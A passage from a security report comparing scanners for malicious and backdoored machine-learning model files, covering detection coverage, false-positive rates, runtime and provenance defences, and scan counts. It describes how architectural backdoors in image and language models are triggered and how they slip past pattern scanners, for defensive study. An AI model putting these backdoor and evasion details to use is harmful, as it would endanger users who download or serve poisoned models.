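Operator lists can still flag software that is unusual rather than malicious. Protect AI's March 2025 scan, *keras-io / TF_Decision_Trees*, rated a decision-tree model "Suspicious" because it contained unknown operators. Palo Alto Networks' rule for unknown operators doesn't let customers approve them individually, so a customer who depends on a trusted custom operator has to allow all unknown operators.

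### What five scanners document

Coverage can differ considerably between scanners. The table shows what the makers of five scanners document for the two formats: Guardian, JFrog's scanner, HiddenLayer's commercial Model Scanner, ModelScan, and ModelAudit, an open-source scanner from the company Promptfoo.

| Scanner | ONNX | TensorFlow SavedModel |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Suspected architectural backdoors (PAIT-ONNX-200) | Suspected architectural backdoors (PAIT-TF-200); unknown operators and operators that run code or read files |
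| JFrog | A threat category for architectural backdoors | Malicious operators and malicious code in Lambda layers |
| HiddenLayer Model Scanner | Backdoors in the graph ("Graph Payload"); unsafe file access | Decompression attacks; lists the format as vulnerable to unauthorised file reading |
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | Not among the supported formats | Unsafe operators such as ReadFile and WriteFile |
| ModelAudit | Custom operators, references to outside files, data integrity, unusual weights | File access, Python calls, operators that run commands, unusual weights |

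ModelScan's documentation for version 0.8.8 supports reports that the tool skips ONNX files, since it lists pickle, SavedModel and two Keras formats but not ONNX. The tool returns one exit code when it finds no vulnerabilities and another when it receives no supported files. Someone who scans a folder of mixed formats could still miss that the ONNX files weren't scanned, because a clean result covers only the other files. The "--show-skipped" option lists the skipped files.

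JFrog's documents are harder to reconcile. *Machine Learning Model Threat Categories* includes ONNX-BACKDOOR, and *ML Models* lists ONNX among the formats that JFrog's product Xray can identify. But *Detecting Malicious AI Models* names nine file types that Xray scans for malicious code, and ONNX isn't one of them. Xray begins with models that run code when they load, and an architectural backdoor doesn't do that. JFrog's scanner on the Hub may make checks that the Xray manual doesn't describe, but a company using Xray shouldn't assume that Xray makes them too.

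HiddenLayer's product has the clearest public history of ONNX backdoor detection. Its *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025) record the first detections on 24 October 2024, two weeks after the ShadowLogic post. The company added three more rules in March 2025 and two in August. Its *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* rates these findings "High", one level below code execution. The document describes all model formats as vulnerable to graph backdoors but lists only ONNX among the files the category covers.

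*ModelAudit* advertises detection of "model backdoors with hidden functionality or suspicious weight patterns". Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* describes no ONNX check that searches for parallel paths. A separate check looks for output neurons whose weights are unusually large or unlike those of their neighbours. This could help find a backdoor trained into the weights, but HiddenLayer's ResNet backdoor leaves the trained weights unchanged, so they would look normal.

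A scanner can support a format without checking it for every threat it can carry. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats* (2025) includes OpenVINO and TensorRT, which can both carry an architectural backdoor, but it describes the checks only in general terms, as "scanning and security checks". The flags PAIT-ONNX-200 and PAIT-TF-200 apply only to ONNX and SavedModel.

### ShadowGenes and the accuracy of graph patterns

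HiddenLayer's ShadowGenes work provides the best published measurements of how well a scanner can recognise patterns in a graph, although those patterns were harmless. While testing signatures for ShadowLogic backdoors, the company's researchers downloaded more than 50,000 models from Hugging Face to keep false positives low. They noticed that they could often tell a model's family, such as ResNet or BERT, from a picture of its graph, and then adapted the backdoor signatures to identify families automatically.

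ShadowGenes first groups nodes into blocks, which are unbranched runs of nodes. A signature lists the operators in several blocks, the connections between the blocks, and how often the whole pattern must occur. It can also contain wildcards, with a question mark standing for exactly one unknown operator and an asterisk for any number. The ResNet signature needed an asterisk because one of its blocks has three convolutions in larger ResNets but only two in ResNet-18.

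Some model families have no single distinctive pattern, so ShadowGenes looks for a combination of common ones. Its signature for the Vision Transformer, an image model, has four parts, each of which also appears in other families. The same approach suits backdoor detection, because a comparison, a switch and a route around the main layers are each common in harmless models but less common together.

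Schulz and Evans tested the family signatures on 1,483 ONNX models from a public collection. ShadowGenes correctly identified 1,430 of them, or 96.42%, and gave seven wrong matches, so it was right 99.51% of the time when it named a family. Results varied by family, and it recognised only eight of 15 MNASNet models.

These figures are probably better than a scanner would achieve on unfamiliar models, because Schulz and Evans adjusted signatures and corrected family labels as they worked through the test collection. They plan further tests on a broader collection. Changes in ONNX also caused errors. Version 17 of the operator set introduced a single operator for layer normalisation, a common step in language models. Older files represent this step as a group of simpler nodes, so signatures made from newer files did not match them. Correcting this raised the detection rate by 50% in several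 families.

Recognising a family is also easier than recognising a backdoor. A ResNet repeats its characteristic pattern many times, and researchers have hundreds of labelled examples to learn from. A backdoor may occur once in a graph, in a form nobody has seen before. The ShadowGenes method ignores constants because they would break up the blocks, but a search for triggers has to detect when a node compares its input with a constant.

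Scanners could also flag models whose architectural family is unknown or doesn't fit their supposed task, as HiddenLayer suggests. A photo classifier that matched no known family of image models would deserve a closer look. But a match wouldn't prove a model safe, because HiddenLayer's backdoored ResNet still contains the repeated blocks that identify it as a ResNet.

Schulz and Evans say they have applied the technique to branches that suggest "malicious manipulation of output", but the accuracy figures cover only model families. HiddenLayer hasn't published how many of the 50,000 downloaded models its backdoor signatures flagged, or how many of those flags were wrong.

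## The case for flagging only with evidence of harm

JFrog did publish an error rate for another kind of flag. In March 2025, when its scanner joined the Hub, the company examined all the models that a pickle scan had labeled "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. It also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog says users ignore these labels because there are so many of them.

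A warning protects people only if they act on it. Someone who has seen "suspicious" on a dozen harmless models will probably download the next flagged model too, even if it is malicious. False alarms therefore make people less likely to heed correct warnings. On this view, a scanner that flags only files it can show to be harmful may protect more people than one that flags every file it can't rule out.

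JFrog has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a scanner that competes with the ones it criticises. It also decided for itself which labels were false. The 96% figure is for pickle files, which contain instructions that a scanner can read, so it does not show how often a flag for an architectural backdoor is wrong.

According to the same announcement, JFrog's scanner eliminates 96% of the Hub's false positives, which is a different claim. If 960 of 1,000 "unsafe" labels are wrong, removing 96% of the wrong ones would leave about 38 wrong labels and 40 correct ones, so about half the remaining labels would still be wrong.

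### Rare attacks and ignored warnings

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare enough. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on teams that monitor security alerts, describes this base-rate problem as a primary cause of alert fatigue, in which people can no longer keep up with warnings or judge them well.

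Let m be the share of files that are malicious, s the share of malicious files that the scanner flags, and f the share of harmless files that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

m × s / (m × s + (1 − m) × f)

If one file in 10,000 is malicious, a scanner that catches every malicious file and flags just one harmless file in 400 will be wrong in about 96% of its flags. JFrog's figure therefore doesn't prove that the pickle scan flags a large share of harmless files.

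The warnings may still be useful even if most are wrong. If 4% of flags are correct and each investigation costs $200, a bank would pay only about $5,000 for each malicious model it found. JFrog's argument applies better to people who notice a label in passing and have nobody to investigate it.

JFrog gives no measurements of how users respond to labels. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, say only that false positives "may" make users take warnings less seriously. They surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners. This suggests people find scanning reassuring, but it doesn't show whether they heed warnings.

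### How JFrog judges embedded code

JFrog's scanner first identifies any code embedded in a model file, which is where JFrog says most scanners stop. It then extracts the code and decompiles it into something close to readable source. It converts the result into a standard form so that it can compare how different files use the same function, then evaluates the code in context and discards the harmless findings.

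One of its false positives is a test file named THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl. Scanners on the Hub rated it unsafe because it used getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use getattr to reach a function that runs system commands, but this file used it to look up "forward", the function that computes a YOLO object detector's output. A scanner that checks only for the name getattr can't distinguish the two uses.

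JFrog also found a malicious model, zpbrent/transfo-xl, that the Hub had marked as safe. When a user loaded it, the file called a function from the widely used Transformers library, which downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model. The call looked like ordinary library code, so scanners relying on lists of dangerous functions missed it. JFrog says its own scan catches the call, and that its download proxy would have blocked the second model.

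### Tests by outside researchers

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on the Hub with three Keras models. Two contained a Lambda layer, which stores custom Python code inside the model. In one of these the layer did nothing, and in the other it opened a command shell. The third model had no Lambda layer. They uploaded each model in both of Keras's file formats, the older HDF5 and the newer .keras.

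| Test model | Protect AI | JFrog | Label on the Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Lambda layer, HDF5 | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, .keras | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, HDF5 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, .keras | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, HDF5 | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| No Lambda layer, .keras | No issue | No issue | Safe |

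JFrog's scanner gave the harmless and malicious layers the same label, although JFrog criticises other scanners for flagging Lambda layers without examining the code inside. The scanner's report described the harmless layers as containing malicious code. Protect AI's scanner warned about both harmless layers but not about either malicious one. Six files are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that JFrog's scanner didn't always work as the company describes.

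The Hub displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns, so adding a scanner can make the overall label more severe but never less. Even if JFrog had cleared the harmless layers, Protect AI's "Suspicious" label would have remained.

Whether that label was wrong depends on what it means. Palo Alto Networks lists "No malicious code is found in Lambda Layer" among the criteria for this Guardian flag. So the flag means that the model can run code, which was true of the harmless models. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between a malicious file and one that merely contains something capable of running code. In their benchmark of artificial pickle and PyTorch files, ModelAudit flagged 60 of 65 harmless groups of files. They count these flags as false positives but say such warnings can still be relevant to security.

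Their results also show that a low false-positive rate can mislead. ModelScan made no mistakes when it reached a verdict, but it failed to finish analyzing 48 of the 70 malicious groups.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for JFrog's approach. It examined popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The Hub had labelled 21 pickle files in them "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were YOLO models that used getattr, as in JFrog's example. Every repository in the sample had more than 1,000 downloads a month, so the result may not hold for obscure models, where an attacker might more easily go unnoticed.

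Qin and colleagues then built a scanner, DITTO, that evaluates suspicious functions by how a file uses them. DITTO intercepts the pickle instructions after the normal loading software finds them. It works through them one at a time, recording each sensitive import, call or change without carrying it out. It then removes the routine steps and passes the record to a large language model, which classifies the actions as normal or abnormal for loading a model.

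The test set contained 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could process. PickleScan is the tool the Hub uses for its own pickle scan, and Fickling is Trail of Bits' scanner.

| Scanner | Files processed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
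| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |

DITTO's result shows that a scanner can avoid most false alarms on pickle files without missing more attacks. The comparison probably overstates its advantage somewhat, because its makers assembled the test set and included files they already knew caused trouble for the other three scanners. They didn't test Guardian or JFrog's scanner. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 70 false alarms for every malicious file, and PickleScan's rate would produce nearly 2,900.

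The results also depend on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, false positives fell from seven to three, but DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those 24 files only demonstrated an attack, for example by running a command that printed a message, and did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors. Anyone who requires evidence of harm has to decide whether a harmless demonstration counts, and the language models evidently classified such demonstrations differently.

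### Protect AI's reply

Flagging only with evidence of harm depends on inspecting the payload, the code that an attacker wants to run. Protect AI warns that this code can be disguised, and describes payloads hidden by compression or encoding and model files packed inside other model files. JFrog's transfo-xl example supports this point, because the harmful code was in a different repository and extracting everything in the first file wouldn't have revealed it.

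Broad rules can also catch attacks that closer inspection misses. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a working attack on CVE-2025-1550, the Keras flaw that Guardian had warned about early. Protect AI's scanner rated the file "Unsafe" under a rule that covers any layer from outside Keras, while JFrog's scanner found no issue.

But disguise is a problem for broad rules too. JFrog points out that attackers can also hide a Lambda layer from a scanner that only checks whether one is present. Protect AI's argument justifies a warning when the scanner can't read or follow the code, but it is much weaker when the scanner has read all of the code and found it harmless, as with a Lambda layer that does nothing. A scanner could report these two cases differently.

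The two standards lead to very different totals. JFrog (2026) identified 495 malicious models on Hugging Face with live payloads, such as code that steals passwords, while Guardian had reported issues in 51,700 models by April 2025.

### What would count as evidence in a graph

An architectural backdoor has no embedded code to extract and decompile. Of JFrog's 13 threat categories, only ONNX-BACKDOOR is about a model giving wrong outputs, and it has no TensorFlow equivalent. JFrog's *Keras model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* gives four steps for checking a suspicious file, from finding the layer to reading its decompiled code. JFrog's ONNX page has no such steps and doesn't explain how to prove that a flagged model has a backdoor.

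The evidence standard does work for some graphs. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* recommends checking which files the ReadFile and WriteFile operators use. Many harmless models read a file the user has chosen, but a model that writes to the file controlling who can log in to the computer is almost certainly malicious. Here the operator and the file name are enough to show the harm, whatever the model's predictions mean.

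An architectural backdoor does harm by changing the model's prediction, but analysts can adapt JFrog's four steps to it. In HiddenLayer's backdoored ResNet, a structural signature could identify the suspicious path. An analyst could then extract the nodes between the input and the point where the path rejoins the network. Converting the stored thresholds back to ordinary colour values would give a readable rule: if any pixel is almost pure red, add a large number to the score for "tench".

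The last step, judging the rule in context, requires evidence that the path changes the answer. The analyst could add a red square to some photographs and run the model on them twice, once as published and once with the suspicious path disconnected. If the answer is "tench" only when the path is connected, the path is causing it. Without this comparison, the analyst could mistake an ordinary error for a backdoor. In Ring and Divyanshu's experiment, even the clean model gave the attacker's answer on 36% of the images with a red square.

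This works because the analyst can read the trigger from the thresholds. If the detector instead compared a checksum of the whole image with a stored value, the analyst might never find an image that matched. The analyst could still force the detector's output to 1. If the model then classified every photograph as "tench", the analyst would know what the path does but not what activates it. A scanner that flagged only confirmed backdoors with known triggers would not flag this file.

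Forcing a detector to activate can also make a harmless model look backdoored. The text model that ignores padding would give the same answer for every text if an analyst forced it to treat every token as padding. Normally this would happen only with an empty text, for which a fixed answer is reasonable. The analyst therefore needs to know which inputs activate the detector as well as what happens when it activates.

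Searching for an unknown trigger automatically is hard in general. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers whether any patch made from a fixed list of pixel values forces a network to choose the same class for every permitted image. Checking one patch against every image is about as hard as proving that small changes to an image can't alter the network's answer. Wurm proves that deciding whether such a patch exists is even harder, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The proof covers the worst case, and an analyst can still read an easy trigger, such as HiddenLayer's red pixel, straight from the graph.

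Automated searches can also find triggers that aren't real. Many treat pixel values as continuous, although an image file allows only certain values. Wurm constructs a tiny network with one input, which can be 0 or 1. Neither value is a trigger, but a search that allows values in between finds one at 0.5. A reconstructed trigger is therefore good evidence only if it still works as an input the model could receive.

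An ONNX flag that met this standard would list the suspicious nodes, the condition that activates them, and an input that shows the effect. Palo Alto Networks' entry for NVIDIA's GEAR-SONIC has none of these, so a publisher who disputes such a flag has nothing specific to answer. Even all three wouldn't establish intent, because the factory model with the rule for failed cameras would produce the same kind of evidence. To know that model is harmless, a user would have to find out who added the rule and why.

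## The case for checking behaviour and origin instead of patterns

Some academic researchers argue that no list of patterns can settle whether a graph is safe. A defender could instead compare the graph with a trusted original, prove that it can't do a particular kind of harm, watch the model as it runs, or find out where the file came from.

Work by Langford and colleagues supports this view. Their backdoors detect triggers with logic gates, small calculations that combine yes-or-no values. One type, the NAND gate, is enough to build any logical test. The researchers searched for ways to make a NAND gate from ordinary neural-network operations that have no weights. With four operations, they found 1,067 exact versions and 7,709 with a small error. The number grew exponentially as they allowed more operations, so no platform could list them all. Harmless graphs can also look suspicious. In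 a graph viewer, part of the ordinary object detector YOLOv5 "looks a lot like a backdoor".

The count is a strong argument against a blocklist of detectors but a weaker one against a rule about paths, because any of these gates could sit on the same kind of side path. Langford and colleagues themselves advise users to look for separate paths in the compiled graph, and suggest banning runs of operations without trainable weights, except runs known to be harmless. They expect these steps to stop most attacks, but they don't treat a clean result as proof of safety.

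### Comparing the graph with a reference

Finding a backdoor is easier for a defender who has a trustworthy version of the same model. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, the survey from the Alan Turing Institute, proposes comparing an exported graph with the architecture its developers intended, to find extra layers, unexpected switches and operations that weren't in the original design. It advises developers to keep an accurate specification of each architecture for this purpose.

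To check HiddenLayer's ResNet, a defender could export a clean ResNet from a standard library, match the two graphs node by node, and list whatever didn't match. The list would contain the colour comparisons, the logic that combines them and the constant that favours "tench". The defender wouldn't need to know the trigger or have a rule for this kind of backdoor. A harmless parallel path in the original design would also appear in the clean graph, so it wouldn't cause a false positive.

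Checking the file's origin could have helped in the dispute over Minish Lab's model.onnx, because Minish Lab had published the script that produced it. An outsider could have run the script and compared the result with the flagged file. If the graphs matched, the outsider would still have needed to check the script and the software it relied on for hidden logic, but a short script is easier to read than a graph with thousands of nodes.

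A model's name isn't enough for the defender to identify the right reference to compare it with. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet18 on PyTorch's model hub differs from both the one in the original research paper and a popular community version. Export software adds more differences, such as merged layers, so two clean exports of the same model may not match node for node. A comparison tool has to treat such changes as harmless without also accepting a malicious one.

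The survey gives no error rates for its proposal and warns that static inspection often misses logic that an attacker has disguised or spread through the network. Comparing a model with a reference also fails if the attacker designed the architecture, because the reference would then contain the backdoor too.

### Proving that users' data stay separate

A defender without a reference can still choose one harmful effect and try to prove that a graph can't produce it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) does this for leaks between users of the same server.

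Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. Each request has its own position in the batch and shouldn't affect the others. An architectural backdoor can break this separation by copying values from one position to another. The attacker sends a request containing the trigger, and the victims are other users whose requests are in the same batch.

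In a "get" attack, the attacker receives the model's reply to the victim. In a "set" attack, the victim receives the reply to the attacker's request. Both only move data, so they work whenever they are triggered. A "steer" attack pushes the victim's reply in a chosen direction, such as refusing or repeating the victim's question. Küchler and colleagues tested steering on three language models, with 100 text samples for each. At the best layer they tried for each model, the steered model repeated the user's input in 88% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the original models.

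The get and set backdoors together added only 19 operators to a language model that had more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. But the attacker can't choose whose requests share the batch, so targeting a particular person is hard.

The researchers' defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, analyses the graph before anyone deploys the model. It tracks whose input could have influenced each value. To save memory, it doesn't keep a full list of users. It keeps only the lowest and highest user numbers, and when an operation combines two values, it combines their pairs:

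(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

User 1's input starts with the pair (1, 1) and user 2's with (2, 2). The model's weights belong to no user, so they have the neutral pair (+∞, −∞). When two values are combined, the result takes the smaller first number and the larger second number. Multiplying user 1's input by a weight therefore still gives (1, 1), while adding user 1's value to user 2's gives (1, 2). A pair with two different numbers means that data from at least two users may have mixed, and no later combination can make the numbers equal again. A model passes if the pair on every output contains only that output's own user number.

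The pairs cover everything that could happen, however rarely, so the checker works even when the trigger is unknown. It rejects a get attack because one operation could write a victim's data into the attacker's output. But a pass rules out only leaks between users. A red-pixel backdoor that processed each image separately would pass, because it changes a user's answer using only that user's image.

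Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 repositories in the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face. They proved that 361 files (21%) had no leaks between users and found possible leaks in 269 (16%). The remaining 1,050 files (62.5%) had neither result. The analysis could fail at several stages because it needs fixed sizes for all the data, the dimension that separates the users, and a rule for every operator in the graph.

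The 269 leaks were unintentional. They came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, a standard ONNX operator that saves memory by rounding numbers to 256 levels. It sets those levels using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If one user's values run from −1 to 1, the levels for those values alone would be about 0.008 apart. If another user's request in the batch contains a 9, the levels must cover −1 to 9 and are about 0.04 apart, so the first user's numbers are rounded five times more coarsely. The researchers think this leak may be difficult to exploit, but the result is more useful than a flag for a suspicious path because it shows which operator is responsible and what can go wrong.

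Each proof applies only to the input sizes used in the analysis. A backdoor could stay inactive at those sizes and work at others, so a company would have to check every size it planned to use. The checks are fairly quick, as even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes.

The Turing Institute survey also describes more general proof tools, such as Marabou, which start from a clean example and check whether any almost identical input would activate a hidden branch. They either prove that none would or return one that does. However, a red square changes some pixels completely, so an image containing it would normally fall outside the small range of changes that such a proof covers.

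### What reviewers find in a model's code

Palo Alto Networks advises opening a flagged model in Netron, which helps only if people can recognise a backdoor when they see one. Two small studies suggest that recognising one is difficult, although both tested people on Python code instead of exported graphs.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models that handle images and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. When triggered, the backdoor adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values. Its code made up about 1% to 1.5% of each altered file. Participants first chose the version they preferred, without being warned of a backdoor, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then told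 them that a backdoor might be present and roughly how it would behave. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

Langford and colleagues had run a similar study with 11 people from a university computer science department. The participants were five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates, although the Turing Institute survey calls them "professional reviewers".

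| | Langford and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 students and graduates | 11 students and 3 industry professionals |
| Choices favouring the backdoored version, before a warning | 12 of 36 (33%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Review time after a warning | 2 minutes per model | 5 minutes for four files, after 15 minutes without a warning |
| Backdoors found | 11 of 30 (37%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |

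The text of Langford and colleagues' paper also gives a lower detection rate, 10 out of 55, but 25 of those 55 reviews were of clean models. Reviewers suspected something in ten of those 25, or 40%, so false suspicions of clean models were about as common as successful detections of real backdoors. Reviewers most often suspected standard code for downloading trained weights, followed by code that rescaled images using fixed numbers.

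Much of the difference between 37% and 4% is probably due to the choice of backdoors. Within the first study, participants found eight of 11 backdoors in two of the architectures but only three of 19 in the other four. Briglia and colleagues also used more complex models and allowed less time per file after the warning.

Both groups of researchers caution that their samples are too small for general conclusions. Participants also had much less time than an analyst investigating a flagged file would have, and no scanner had pointed them to particular lines. A graph might be easier to check than code. Langford and colleagues consider the compiled graph one of the clearest places to look for a separate path, but neither study measured how well people check graphs.

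Language models could do some of this reading. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored architectures from their study to GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. GPT-3.5 found no backdoors. Bard found many but also flagged harmless code and sometimes refused to answer. The test is almost three years old, so it is weak evidence of what current models could find.

### Watching a model's internal values

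Because their participants did so badly, Briglia and colleagues built a detector that works while the model runs. Their backdoor adds its numbers at one layer, which disturbs the usual progression of values from layer to layer. For each input x, the detector measures how similar the values at each layer are to those at the next:

ψ(x) = [cos(φ₀, φ₁), cos(φ₁, φ₂), …, cos(φ_(L−1), φ_L)]

Here φ₀ to φ_L are the model's internal values at successive layers. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. BLIP gives 12 such measurements per input, and Qwen3-VL gives 108, three at each of 36 steps.

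The defender then trains an isolation forest on these measurements from clean inputs. It repeatedly divides the examples at random and treats an input as unusual if it is separated from the rest after only a few divisions. The defender sets the alarm threshold using additional clean inputs, so this method needs no examples of the backdoor in action.

| Model and task | Triggered inputs detected | False alarms on clean inputs | Trigger identified as the main cause | Alarm stopped by removing it |
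|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, finding images from text | 92.4% | 9.93% | 94.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, questions about images | 100% | 2.6% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The last two columns show how an alarm could lead to a confirmed backdoor. The researchers identified the word that contributed most to each alarm, removed it and ran the detector again. If the alarm stops, an analyst has a likely trigger, which a structural flag doesn't provide, and can test whether it changes the model's answer.

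False alarms would be a problem in regular use. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, the BLIP detector would raise about 990 false alarms for each triggered request, and the Qwen3-VL detector about 260. The false-alarm rates come from clean inputs, so they don't show how often the detectors would flag an unaltered model when it was given the trigger. BLIP's trigger was a Cyrillic letter in place of an identical-looking Latin one, which might be unusual enough to disturb an unaltered model too.

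The detector can't help someone decide whether to download a flagged file, because it can detect a backdoor only once somebody uses the trigger. It also needs access to the model's internal values and clean examples of the task. Briglia and colleagues tested it only on their own type of backdoor, and acknowledge that an attacker could design one that disturbs the internal values less. The detector would probably miss HiddenLayer's ResNet backdoor, which changes the scores after the network finishes its normal calculation.

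A user could also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Langford and colleagues added small trainable layers before a model's input and after its output, which might distort a trigger before it reached the backdoor's detector. They report that this disrupted their backdoors with a small loss of accuracy, but describe the protection as partial.

### Recording system calls

Some harmful behaviour is visible without looking inside the model. A program makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system, whenever it opens a file, connects to a network or starts another program. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs a model while recording these calls.

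ModelShield separates calls caused by the model from background activity, then compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern matches if a model opens a private login key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there. The tool still relies on a list of patterns, but they describe actions. An attacker can rewrite or hide the code that steals a key, but still has to send the key out of the computer. In Ali and Case's tests, ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion variants, including four attacks that misused TensorFlow's own operators.

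Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer and had 108 downloads in three days. It was presented as a model that needs about 300 megabytes, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. By 19 August, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models and found 105 more malicious ones.

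The original 41 used pickle or other Python formats that can run code. None was an ONNX or TensorFlow model, although the scan included roughly 4,500 ONNX models.

ModelShield flagged none of 252 harmless models in a separate test, but it caught only 47 of 84 malicious ones. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of these only printed a message. Most of the others failed because of missing software, the wrong operating system or errors in the malicious code. File scanners can still find threats that ModelShield misses. In a sample of 10,000 models, four such scanners flagged 565. Eight of these were malicious, and ModelShield had found five of the eight. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which Ali and Case consider practical for a large platform.

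A backdoor made only of arithmetic would leave no trace for ModelShield to find. When a computer runs HiddenLayer's ResNet, the software makes system calls to read the file, reserve memory and perhaps use a graphics processor. After that, the processor can compare, multiply and add numbers without a system call for each step. The backdoor's calculations run on every image, with or without a red square. The square changes only the numbers in memory, so the software returns "tench" in the same way as any other label.

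ModelShield also tests models with artificial inputs, such as random images, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. Even the right trigger wouldn't expose a backdoor that only changes a label, because that doesn't require a harmful system call. When a wrong output does lead to a harmful action, other software may carry it out. In HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic*, the backdoor changes a web address that the model writes, but an external tool makes the connection, so a test of the model alone wouldn't record it. Such a test could detect a WriteFile operator running in a SavedModel, because writing a file requires a system call.

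### What signatures and provenance prove

A user can check who published a model instead of examining what it does. The publisher creates a digital signature by calculating a short fingerprint of the file and signing it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner of the private key signed this exact file. If someone adds a backdoor to a signed ResNet, the old signature will no longer match the file.

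Küchler and colleagues believe the main risk comes from third parties who convert models to formats such as ONNX or share fine-tuned versions. Signatures help less here, because even a harmless conversion produces a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. Whoever converted the model would have to sign the new file, and users would have to decide whether to trust that person.

A valid signature doesn't mean a model is safe. An attacker can sign a backdoored file, and an honest publisher can sign one without knowing about the backdoor. For NVIDIA's GEAR-SONIC, a signature could confirm that the flagged file came from NVIDIA, but it wouldn't show why Guardian flagged it.

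The software that runs ONNX models has limited support for signing. *ShadowLogic: Backdoors in Any Whitebox LLM* (2025), a later paper on HiddenLayer's technique, notes that the ONNX Runtime documentation describes no built-in way to verify a file's integrity or sign its graph. Publishers can sign files with separate tools, but signatures protect only users who check them.

Provenance is a record of how someone made a model, including the source code, data, weights and export software. If the record is complete, an investigator can find which step introduced an unexplained branch. Langford and colleagues argue that provenance should cover the architecture and its individual components, and they call full provenance "the only way to truly trust a model".

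Even this may not be enough, by their own reasoning. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that checking source code can't rule out a backdoor, because the compiler that turns the code into a program could add one. Export software could do the same to a model. The record would then accurately list clean source code and a well-known export tool, even though the file contained a backdoor. Comparing the exported graph with the source architecture could reveal the addition, if the comparison didn't rely on the same compromised tool.

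Provenance is most useful for questions that users can't answer by inspecting the graph. For the factory model with the rule for failed cameras, a signed history of changes could show which engineer added the colour comparisons and the reason they gave at the time, though the user would still have to decide whether to believe the engineer.

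## What the published scan counts say about prevalence

The value of tracing a model's history or taking its graph apart depends partly on how common architectural backdoors are. The figures people usually quote come from Protect AI's 2025 update on its Guardian scanner. By 1 April that year, about six months after Guardian launched on the Hub, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models.

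These totals cover every threat Guardian looks for, including pickle files that run code and archives that write to the user's disk as they unpack. The update mentions "additional architectural backdoors" that Guardian found after its coverage expanded to TensorFlow, but it gives no number for them or for any other type of threat. The 51,700 models could therefore include thousands with a suspected architectural backdoor, or only a few dozen.

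The totals are also old. Guardian was still reporting PAIT-ONNX-200 in July 2026, according to Palo Alto Networks' entry for GEAR-SONIC. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) puts the number of public model repositories on the Hub at 3,273,389 by that November, more than twice as many as Guardian had covered by April 2025. Palo Alto Networks now advertises more than 3 million "third-party artifacts prescanned" on its product page, but doesn't say how many it flagged. The company is presumably counting a different unit there, since the figure is lower than the 4.47 million versions in the 2025 total.

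### Issues, models and versions

The 352,000 issues across 51,700 flagged models average about 6.8 per model. One model can have several issues because Guardian has separate codes for separate dangers. Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, a database entry from November 2024, lists five codes for a single repository, none of them for an architectural backdoor: two for Keras Lambda layers and one each for a pickle file, a PyTorch file and a TensorFlow operator.

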